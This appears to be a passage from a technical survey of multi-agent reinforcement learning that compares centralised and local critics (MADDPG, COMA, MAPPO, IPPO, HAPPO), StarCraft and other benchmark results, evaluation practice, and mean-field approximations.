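Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave every agent its own joint-action critic. Their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient or MADDPG, extends a single-agent method called DDPG. Agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$ maps its observation $o_i$ directly to an action, such as a direction of movement, without randomising. The agents store their play in a replay buffer, and each agent repeats two updates on random draws from it:

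1. It moves its critic $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $x$ contains all agents' observations, towards the target
$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'\big(x',\mu_1'(o_1'),\dots,\mu_n'(o_n')\big).$$
Here $x'$ and $o_j'$ are the next observations, and $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are slowly updated copies of the networks that keep the target steady.
2. It moves its policy parameters along the average of
$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}.$$
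The second factor is the direction in which a small change in the agent's action would raise its value, and the first translates this into a change in the policy.

In MADDPG, each agent's critic learns from that agent's own reward, so the method also works when the agents' rewards conflict. COMA and MAPPO assume a common reward.

Lowe and colleagues argue that conditioning the critic on every agent's actions makes the environment stationary, because the next-state probabilities given those actions do not depend on anyone's policy. This removes only part of the non-stationarity that affects independent learners. The target $y_i$ includes the value of later play, which still changes with the other agents' policies. The actor update also takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, so an agent improves its policy partly against the others' outdated behaviour.

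In the original tests, MADDPG agents competed against DDPG agents, which are independent learners. In one game, three slow predators chased a faster prey around obstacles. The table shows how many times the predators touched the prey per episode.

| Speed of the prey | Predators | Against MADDPG prey | Against DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| 30% faster | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
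| Twice as fast | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| Twice as fast | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

MADDPG predators did better against DDPG prey than DDPG predators did against MADDPG prey. But the ranking depends on the opponent. When the prey was twice as fast, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did. These results come from three training runs per method, and Lowe and colleagues did not measure how much any agent could gain by changing its policy.

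They also noticed that competing agents overfit to their opponents, so they trained two or three policies for each agent and picked one at random for every episode. In a game where a lone adversary tries to find a target that two other agents are hiding, an adversary with several policies stayed at the target for 5.55 frames on average, compared with 4.25 for one with a single policy.

MADDPG now serves mainly as a baseline. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) still uses it for comparison on tasks with continuous actions, partly because few competing methods have public code.

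### COMA

When a whole team receives one reward, an agent cannot easily tell how much it contributed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called COMA. It trains one joint-action critic for the team and gives each agent its own advantage:

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big).$$

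The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the team's expected value if agent $i$ resampled its action from its policy while the other agents kept their actions.

Suppose ten agents each choose at random between a right and a wrong action, and the team's reward is the number of right choices, which averages 5. If one agent chooses correctly, the total can be anything from 1 to 10, so subtracting the average gives that agent an advantage between −4 and 5, depending on the others' choices. COMA averages over only the agent's own two actions, keeping the others' actions fixed, so their contributions cancel. If $k$ of the others chose correctly, the agent's advantage is $(k+1)-(k+0.5)=0.5$, whatever $k$ is.

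The baseline does not bias the gradient, because an agent may subtract any term that does not depend on its own action, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. The probabilities of the agent's actions always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ under its policy is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by such a term.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent $i$'s own actions, because a network with one output per joint action would be far too large. A single pass through the critic therefore gives all the values in the formula.

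### MAPPO

MAPPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines PPO with a critic that estimates the value of the global state. The agents usually share one policy network with parameters $\theta$. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],$$

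where $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of agent $i$'s action. In its simplest form, the advantage is $\hat A=r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)$. All agents receive the same $\hat A$, so MAPPO does not try to separate their contributions. In the game with ten agents, an agent that chose correctly would again get an advantage between −4 and 5. Independent PPO differs only in that each agent's critic estimates values from its own history.

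Sharing a policy network among agents can rule out good joint policies. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which $n$ agents choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all agents must use the same probabilities, their best policy is to choose each number with probability 1/2, which earns $2/2^n$ on average. That is half the maximum for two agents and about 0.2% of it for ten. Adding an identifying number to each agent's input, as COMA does, lets a shared network give each agent a different policy.

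### The same gradient with more noise

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether a centralised critic actually helps decentralised policies. Their proof begins with the relation between two accurate critics. If $h$ is the joint history of all agents, the local value is the average of the joint one:

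$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

In the matching game this is just $0.5=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0$. The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which depends only on the agent's own history and action. Averaging over everything else therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

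Both critics thus give the same expected gradient. With the local critic, the averaging happens while the critic learns. With the centralised one, it happens during the policy updates, which makes them noisier. The extra variance is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\rVert^2\Big],$$

which is never negative. In the matching game, the local critic's value for heads is always 0.5, while the centralised critic's value jumps between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25.

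The noise comes from the other agents' observations as well as their actions. In another example, two agents each see a random bit and choose a bit. The team receives 10 if both agents choose the bit the other saw, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than guess, so the local value is always 0. The joint value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 50.

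The result also means that a centralised critic cannot solve the climbing game. The critic soon learns that $(a_0,b_0)$ is worth 11, but agent A's gradient still averages over B's actions. When both agents play at random, this gradient therefore favours $a_2$, as it does for an independent learner. In experiments, agents with either type of critic ended up at $(a_2,b_2)$, which is not an equilibrium. A single controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11.

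Lowe and colleagues argued that centralised critics reduce variance. In their example, $N$ agents choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns 1 only if all of them choose 1. When the agents estimate the gradient from a single reward, the estimate is zero unless they all choose 1, which happens on average once in 1,024 rounds with ten agents. A joint-action critic does not help, because in a one-step game its value equals the reward. An accurate local critic assigns a value of 1/512 to choosing 1 and zero to choosing 0, so the estimate slightly favours 1 for every agent that chooses it, and is zero only if all ten choose 0. However, the local critic first has to learn the value 1/512 from very rare rewards.

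The variance theorem compares critics without baselines. A COMA agent subtracts a baseline, which can affect the variance more than the choice of critic does, as in the game where ten agents add up their right choices. If both critics use a baseline, the same averaging argument applies, and COMA's advantages vary at least as much as local ones. In the matching game, COMA's advantages are 0.5 or −0.5, while the local advantage is always 0.

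The theorem is less informative about MAPPO and independent PPO, because their critics estimate the value of a situation, not of an action. In the matching game, both methods subtract 0.5 from the observed reward, so their advantages are 0.5 or −0.5.

### Critics that see only the state

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to critics that take the state as input but not the agents' histories. When agents have partial observations, such a critic can give a biased gradient, because the agents' actions depend on their histories.

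Their main example is a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. In each round, the agents can listen or open a door. If both listen, the reward is −2 and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors.

Suppose the agents listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer. The opening is worth −12.175 on average, because they often choose different doors, and the whole episode is worth −16.175. A critic whose only input is the tiger's location has no record of how often the agents have listened. Two of the three steps are listening steps, so its estimate gives each one a two-thirds chance of being followed by another. That makes three listening steps on average instead of two, for a value of −18.175.

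The error is much larger after some histories. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right door is worth about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for the extra listening.) The state critic's value for listening is still −18.175, wherever the tiger is, so it doesn't reflect what the agents have learned by listening.

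This also limits COMA's convergence proof. Foerster and colleagues reduced COMA to a single-agent actor-critic algorithm, which converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions. According to Lyu and colleagues, the reduction is valid only if the agents can observe the full state.

The bias is small when the latest observation gives an agent nearly all the information it needs. In most of the StarCraft battles that Lyu and colleagues tested, COMA did best with a state critic, apparently because distant units outside an agent's view rarely affect its best action. The bias even helped in another game, where two agents push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or a far one for a reward of 100. Agents with the state critic reached the far target, while agents with unbiased critics settled for the near one. The theory gives no reason to expect that the bias will usually help this much.

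A critic can also take both the joint history and the state as input. The resulting policy gradient is unbiased, because averaging the critic's values over the possible states gives the value of the history, but it has the highest variance of any of these critics. Lyu and colleagues still recommend this critic as the default for unfamiliar tasks because it is easier to train than one that takes only the history.

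### Critics that lag behind the policies

These theorems assume that the critics have converged to the exact values of the current policies. In practice the policies keep changing, so a learned critic is always somewhat out of date.

A change in a partner's policy affects local critics more than joint-action critics. Suppose the partner in the matching game changes from showing heads 50% of the time to 90%. The local value of heads should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, closing nine tenths of the gap takes 22 more samples of heads, and the gradient is biased in the meantime. The joint-action critic's values of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch remain correct. In longer games, joint-action values also go out of date, because they include rewards from later play, but their targets are less noisy than those of a local critic.

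A local critic tends to give more biased updates and a centralised critic noisier ones, and which is worse depends on the task. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues in 2021, the two performed about equally in most games. In the tiger game, however, agents with local critics did better, while agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and learned to open the same door straight away. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy updates, which made it unlikely that both agents would listen and then open the correct door together, so the risky plan never looked worthwhile.

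Both problems get worse with more agents. Each additional agent enlarges a centralised critic's input and can increase the variance of its gradient, while a local critic has to average over the behaviour of more partners.

### Updating agents in sequence

Even with accurate critics, agents that update simultaneously can interfere with each other. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents whose shared reward is the product of their actions, $a_1a_2$. Each agent draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each agent may move its mean by at most 1 per update.

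Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 raises its own mean to 0.75. Agent 1's mean was negative before this update, so agent 2 lowers its own to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but together they lower it to −0.56. If agent 2 updates after agent 1 instead, it raises its mean to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). They rely on a decomposition of the joint advantage. Number the agents in the order in which they update, and let $Q^{1:j}(s,a_{1:j})$ be the expected value when the first $j$ agents' actions are fixed and the rest follow their policies. The contribution of agent $j$ is

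$$A^j(s,a_{1:j-1},a_j)=Q^{1:j}(s,a_{1:j})-Q^{1:j-1}(s,a_{1:j-1}).$$

In the sum of these terms over all agents, everything cancels except the first and last values, so

$$A(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^nA^j(s,a_{1:j-1},a_j).$$

The division of the joint advantage among agents depends on their order. In the matching game, if both agents play at random and happen to show heads, the joint advantage is $1-0.5=0.5$. The first agent's term is 0, because heads is no better than tails before the partner has chosen, and the second agent's term is 0.5. Each agent has to take the earlier agents' changes into account, so *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023) is only partly right to describe the decomposition as letting agents learn independently while improving the team's performance.

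In every round of HATRPO, the agents do the following:

1. They estimate the joint advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ from a batch of play under the current policies, and draw a random order.
2. When agent $m$'s turn comes, it weights the advantage by how much the earlier agents have changed the probabilities of their actions:
$$M_m=\hat A(s,a)\prod_{j<m}\frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j\mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j\mid s)}.$$
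3. It chooses the policy that maximises the average of $\Big(\frac{\pi_m^{\text{new}}(a_m\mid s)}{\pi_m^{\text{old}}(a_m\mid s)}-1\Big)M_m$, while keeping the average divergence from its old policy below a limit $\delta$.

*Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same estimator, apart from a misprint in the first ratio. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead of the limit on divergence. Both algorithms need only one critic for the whole team, and the agents may have different action sets and separate networks.

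The theory covers an idealised version, in which agents know the exact advantages and pay a penalty for changing their policies. If $J$ is the team's expected return and $L_m$ is agent $m$'s expected contribution $A^m$ after the earlier agents' updates, then

$$J(\pi^{\text{new}})\ \ge\ J(\pi^{\text{old}})+\sum_{m=1}^n\Big[L_m-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_m^{\text{old}},\pi_m^{\text{new}}\big)\Big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

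An agent can always make its term in the bound zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so maximising that term never lowers the bound, and the team's return never falls.

Kuba and colleagues also proved that every limit point of this process is a Nash equilibrium in fully cooperative games, if every order of the agents has some fixed positive probability and the policies give every action some minimum probability. The condition on the order means that any agent may go first, and an agent that goes first would change its policy if it could gain by doing so alone.

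Fully cooperative games are Markov potential games, in which independent policy gradients already converge to an equilibrium with exact gradients and small enough steps. The idealised sequential method also needs small steps, because its penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600 when $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages are no larger than 1. HATRPO and HAPPO replace the penalty with $\delta$ or clipping to allow larger steps, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. The equilibrium may still be a poor one. For example, if both agents in the climbing game are at the equilibrium worth 7, neither can improve by updating first.

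### Learning from the best joint actions

With a centralised critic, an agent that acts well can still receive a bad score because a teammate acted badly, a problem called the centralised-decentralised mismatch. An earlier remedy is to write the joint value as a weighted sum of the agents' own values, so that each agent learns from its own term. Such a sum cannot represent cases where the value of one agent's action depends on another's action. More flexible combinations can represent these cases, but all agents then usually learn from the joint value again.

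Wang and colleagues proposed ignoring bad joint actions. For each situation drawn from the replay buffer, their method samples 10 joint actions from the agents' policies, or 20 if actions are continuous, and keeps the two with the highest joint value according to the critic. Each agent then raises the probability of its own action in each of these two.

In the climbing game, this could avoid the trap that ordinary policy gradients fall into. If both agents start at random, a sample of 10 joint actions contains $(a_0,b_0)$ with probability 69%. A critic with correct values would rank it first, and both agents would move towards it together. Hysteretic learners reach the same outcome by giving less weight to low rewards, but they overestimate actions that sometimes get high rewards by chance. Ranking by a critic's expected values avoids this error if the critic is accurate.

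However, the critic that Wang and colleagues use cannot represent the climbing game correctly. It computes the joint value from each agent's own action values, and raising one of these can never lower the joint value, so each agent's ranking of its actions must be the same whatever its partner does. But in the climbing game, $a_0$ is A's best action against $b_0$ and its worst against $b_1$.

The method outperformed six others on StarCraft battles, but the comparison used only three random seeds and did not include MAPPO or HAPPO. The method also requires a common reward, because agents with conflicting interests would not agree on which joint actions to keep.

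### Why conflicting interests remain a problem

At best, a centralised critic gives each agent the exact gradient of its own value, which is not enough to guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. For example, suppose two MADDPG agents play a continuous version of matching pennies, in which they choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1 and receive $xy$ and $-xy$. If their critics are exact and each agent uses the other's current action, their updates are those of simultaneous gradient play, so they spiral away from the equilibrium at $x=y=0$.

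Taking turns does not solve the problem either. Suppose the first agent moves to $x'=x+\eta y$, and the second then moves to $y'=y-\eta x'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant, so the agents no longer spiral outwards, but they circle the equilibrium forever unless they start there. HATRPO's guarantee fails here because it requires one return that every agent wants to raise. When rewards differ, each agent's advantage still splits into a sum with one term per agent, but the other agents have no reason to make their terms positive.

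In two-player zero-sum games, regularisation can make circling policies converge, with or without a centralised critic. No remedy is known to work in every general-sum game. Knowing every agent's exact value for every joint action is equivalent to knowing all the payoffs of a matrix game, and finding a Nash equilibrium from those payoffs is still PPAD-hard.

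## Independent and centralised training compared on cooperative tasks

Local and centralised critics give the same expected policy gradient if they are accurate, but learned critics are never fully accurate, so only experiments can show which kind trains better agents. Most of these experiments compare independent PPO (IPPO), which uses local critics, with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic sees the global state.

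### StarCraft battles

The most popular test has been the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only the area around it and receives the same reward as its teammates. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, ran IPPO on 16 SMAC maps at the hardest difficulty. On three difficult maps, IPPO beat MAPPO and QMIX, a Q-learning method that uses the global state to combine each agent's action values into a team value. The MAPPO scores came from another group's report, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also gave their own agents critics that saw the full state, and these agents did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

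A year later, Yu, Velu and colleagues trained both methods on 23 maps with six random seeds each (*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, 2021). The table compares median win rates from the two studies after up to 10 million steps.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
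| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |

On the corridor map, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 enemies. MAPPO's win rate rose from 0% to 100% between the two studies, far more than any gap between IPPO and MAPPO within the 2021 study. One likely reason is the critic's input. The global state that SMAC provides leaves out details like which unit the agent controls and which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues found that critics with only this state did poorly on the harder maps, and that adding the agent's own observation fixed the problem. Joining all the agents' observations into one input worked badly, especially with many agents.

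With the better input, MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally on most maps. The clearest exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, which MAPPO won 94% of the time and IPPO 70%. The four-percentage-point gap in the hydralisk battle means little, because IPPO's win rate there had a standard deviation of 33 points across seeds. Both methods won more than 96% of their battles on 17 of the 23 maps, so those maps are of little use for comparing them.

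### Particle worlds, football and Hanabi

Yu and colleagues also tested three other environments. In the particle worlds, agents move around a square to cover landmarks or guide each other to targets. Over ten seeds, IPPO matched MAPPO in the landmark task and scored slightly lower in the two tasks that require communication. In short football scenarios, PPO agents scored a goal in 66% to 95% of attempts, compared with 3% to 16% for QMIX. The football results can't show whether a centralised critic helps, because every player observed the full state, which made IPPO and MAPPO the same algorithm.

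The strongest evidence that centralised information helps comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards.

| Players | MAPPO, average score | IPPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

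The gap grows with the number of players. With five players, the methods' average scores differ by 2.29 points but their best seeds differ by only 0.62, so much of MAPPO's advantage comes from performing more consistently across seeds. These averages cover as few as three seeds, each trained for up to 10 billion steps.

### Why PPO may suit independent learners

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues attributed IPPO's strength to PPO's clipping of policy updates. They also clipped the critic's updates. With neither kind of clipping, the agents did badly on all six maps tested. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps.

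To test whether clipping helps only by slowing down learning, they removed it and lowered the learning rate instead, but performance did not recover. They suggested that clipping prevents occasional destructive updates, so that each agent's partners, and therefore the decision problem it faces, change less abruptly.

Yu and colleagues' experiments with MAPPO fit this explanation. Agents often learned worse policies when the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ was 0.2, its usual value, or higher. Reusing each batch of data 15 times also led to poor policies on hard maps, while reusing it 5 or 10 times worked well. A lower $\epsilon$ and less reuse both limit how much the policies change in one round. But the evidence is indirect, because neither study measured how much the partners' changes disrupted learning, and clipping also helps single agents.

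IPPO can still fail when coordination is risky. In a stag hunt with a penalty for hunting alone, it had the same difficulty that independent Q-learners have in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that the SMAC maps they tested don't contain this problem, perhaps because agents in a battle can coordinate through a series of easier decisions instead of one simultaneous choice.

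### Battles that agents can play from memory

A more basic weakness of SMAC is that each map starts with the same units in the same places every time. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number, so they could do little more than replay a fixed sequence of actions. These agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four.

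Three of those four are the maps in the first table, so memorised sequences do not explain IPPO's best-known results. However, Ellis and colleagues also note that SMAC units see further than they can shoot and start close to the enemy. Each agent therefore sees most of what it needs, so a centralised critic can add little information.

The SMACv2 benchmark draws the units and starting positions at random for each battle and gives each unit type its real sight and attack range. Agents that saw only the time step failed on every map. Yet IPPO and MAPPO still performed almost identically over three seeds and 10 million steps, which suggests that MAPPO gained little from the global state. QMIX, which also uses the global state, learned from fewer samples than MAPPO and clearly beat it on two maps.

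*AIR* (2024) states that a 100% win rate is impossible on SMACv2 because the random line-ups can be very uneven. This limit applies mainly to maps where the enemy has extra units, since teams of equal size get the same unit types.

Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, so the others must infer the enemy's position from their teammates' behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some of these battles when all agents could see the enemies in range, but did poorly under this restriction. IPPO was not tested, but a centralised critic should help more here than on the standard maps. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) describes another extension, MessySMAC, which makes the observations themselves random.

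### Shared networks

The IPPO agents in both StarCraft studies shared one policy network and one critic network, so they were not independent learners in the strict sense. Each update changed every agent's policy at once, and Yu and colleagues report that sharing networks makes learning more efficient. The StarCraft results show that agents can learn without the global state, but they do not show that agents can learn well from their own experience alone.

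One of the particle-world tasks comes closer to testing this, with a speaker that knows the target and a listener that must reach it. Yu and colleagues gave the two agents separate networks because their observations and actions differ. IPPO did only slightly worse than MAPPO, but this is a simple task with two agents.

Researchers also use the names IPPO and MAPPO inconsistently. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) uses IPPO for agents with separate policies but centralised critics. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, count MAPPO as an independent method because its critic does not take the joint action as input. A comparison is therefore clear only if it states the critics' inputs and which networks the agents share.

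### Tuning and reporting

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. Reported scores for QMIX on the same SMAC map varied widely, even between papers with the same game version, training time and stated settings. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

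The choice of maps can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data from the original SMAC experiments. Across all 14 maps, QMIX outperformed a simpler method that adds up the agents' action values. On a subset of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a typical number for a published paper, the two methods performed equally well and the simpler one learned faster.

They proposed a standard protocol with these defaults:

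- Researchers train each method ten times on a fixed set of tasks and give all methods the same computing budget for tuning.
- Methods that need fresh data, such as PPO, train for 20 million steps, and methods that reuse old data train for 2 million.
- Every 10,000 steps, the agents play 32 test episodes. The best joint policy from training then plays 320 more for the final score.
- Papers report 95% confidence intervals and publish the raw data.

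Yu and colleagues had already used equally large searches to tune PPO, QMIX and MADDPG. They ran six seeds, and the SMACv2 experiments used three, both fewer than the recommended ten. The protocol makes comparisons fairer, but scoring the best policy found during training can hide instability, because agents that find a good joint policy and then lose it get the same score as agents that keep it.

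### The price of decentralisation

Win rates also don't measure how far a team is from the best possible result. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses problems small enough to calculate that gap. Four agents each maintain one component of a machine. At every step, each agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing, based only on how likely that component is to be damaged or broken. The team pays for inspections, repairs and the risk of system failure.

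The machine works as long as at least $k$ of its four components do. For each $k$, a planning algorithm that controls all four components achieves a near-optimal cost $C^*$. The price of decentralisation is $(C-C^*)/C^*$, where $C$ is the agents' cost. The table shows this price for the best of ten training runs.

| Components needed | MAPPO | IPPO | Average of seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
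| 3 | 2.1% | 2.2% | |
| 2 | 6.8% | 5.3% | |
| 1 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 10.3% |

Redundancy matters far more than the choice of critic. When every component is essential, each agent only has to keep its own component working, but when one working component is enough, the agents must agree on who does the repairs. The near-optimal plan in that case is to maintain the two components cheapest to repair and let the other two fail.

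Giving the agents more information did not solve this coordination problem. In one of the seven methods, every agent's policy received information about all four components during both training and use, but the agents chose their actions separately. This method still cost 6.8% more than the near-optimal plan at $k=1$. A Q-learner that chose all four actions together came within 0.8% of the near-optimal cost. All seven methods still beat the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the near-optimal plan at $k=1$.

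The comparison used ten seeds and 20 million steps for the PPO methods, as the standard protocol recommends. However, both PPO methods shared networks between agents, and the problems had to be small enough for the planner to solve. Bhustali and colleagues leave open how much performance is lost in larger systems.

### Choosing a method for a simulated market

In *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues had to choose between independent and centralised training for a simulation of Italy's electricity market. They used the simulation, which has 16 power companies and a policymaker, to test what happens if gas plants no longer include the carbon price in their bids. The task is not cooperative, because each company maximises its own profit.

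One study of competing companies used IPPO, with separate networks for every agent, instead of a centralised critic. The companies would not share the information that such a critic needs, and its memory use grew steeply with the number of agents. The study also cited the StarCraft results as evidence that a centralised critic brings no substantial advantage.

As a check, Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO with three seeds in each of two policy cases. Both methods predicted slightly lower costs and much higher emissions when the bids left out the carbon price. But companies trained with IPPO built more solar power and those trained with MAPPO built more offshore wind, so similar totals can come from different joint policies. The researchers describe the outcome as an equilibrium, but steady and similar training curves are only weak evidence for this because they don't measure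 exploitability.

MAPPO has an advantage in some applications. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and sustained higher returns in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition.

### High scores and equilibrium

A joint policy can have zero exploitability without maximising team return. Suppose two components of a machine have failed, and the machine needs only one of them to run. One agent can repair the first component for 50, and another can repair the second for 30. If neither agent repairs, the team pays 240 for the failure. If only the first agent repairs, the team pays 50. This is an equilibrium with zero exploitability, because the cost would rise to 240 if the first agent stopped repairing and to 80 if the second agent also repaired. Yet the team pays two thirds more than it would if only the second agent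 did the repair.

Teams do get stuck in this way. Bhustali and colleagues also had agents play the climbing game for 25 rounds per episode, with 30 seeds per method and a best possible total of 275. An actor-critic method with a centralised critic usually settled at 175, the total from playing the equilibrium worth 7 in every round. MAPPO and IPPO also failed to reach the best total, while the methods that chose both agents' actions together reached it consistently.

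Bad luck in sampling can lead agents to a poor equilibrium even when the exact gradients point to the best one. In an example from Corrado and Hanna, two agents choose A or B. Each gets 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner that picks at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4. But if both agents play at random for four rounds, there is a 32% chance that they never choose A together. Every choice of A in those rounds then earns 0, so the agents move towards B and can end up in the equilibrium where each gets 2.

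A centralised critic that takes only the state as input does not correct this error, because the joint action is missing from its data too. Corrado and Hanna instead centralised the choice of actions during data collection, making joint actions that had come up too rarely more likely. This raised the probability of reaching the best joint policy by 10% to 20% in their experiments. The approach is difficult for large teams because they have too many joint actions.

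## Replacing neighbours by their mean action

A centralised critic that takes every agent's action as input gets harder to train with each additional agent. It also needs a fixed number of agents, but in a simulated battle some of them die. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) replaced the separate actions with the mean action, the empirical distribution of the actions an agent's neighbours take. If 30 of 40 neighbours move and 10 attack, the mean action is 75% move and 25% attack. With five possible actions, the critic needs only five extra inputs, however many neighbours there are. The number of agents stays finite, unlike in mean-field games, where each agent responds to how an infinite population is distributed over states.

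### From joint actions to the mean action

The derivation begins by assuming that agent $i$'s value is an average of pairwise terms, one for each of its $N$ neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\frac1N\sum_k Q_i(s,a_i,a_k).$$

Each neighbour's action $a_k$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Let $\bar a$ be the average of these vectors and $\delta_k=a_k-\bar a$ the fluctuation of neighbour $k$ around it. Taylor's theorem gives

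$$Q_i(s,a_i,a_k)=Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)+\nabla Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)\cdot\delta_k+\tfrac12\,\delta_k^{\top}H_k\,\delta_k,$$

where $H_k$ contains the second derivatives at some point between $\bar a$ and $a_k$. The fluctuations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel when we average over the neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)+\frac1{2N}\sum_k\delta_k^{\top}H_k\,\delta_k.$$

Dropping the remainder gives the mean-field approximation, $Q_i(s,a)\approx Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)$.

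If the gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two actions, each $\delta_k^{\top}H_k\delta_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, so the total error is at most $M$. Yang and colleagues argue that these terms tend to cancel when the neighbours are similar. However, the bound does not shrink with more neighbours, and if the function curves upwards in every direction, all the terms are positive and cannot cancel.

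### What the average hides

The curvature turns out not to matter, because it is not a property of the game. A neighbour takes one action at a time, so the game fixes the pairwise function only at the one-hot vectors, and any smooth function through those points will do. The simplest choice is linear:

$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)=\sum_d\bar a_d\,Q_i(s,a_i,d),$$

where $\bar a_d$ is the share of neighbours taking action $d$. The second derivatives are then zero and the approximation is exact. Any loss must come from the first step, which assumes that interactions are pairwise and that one function describes all neighbours.

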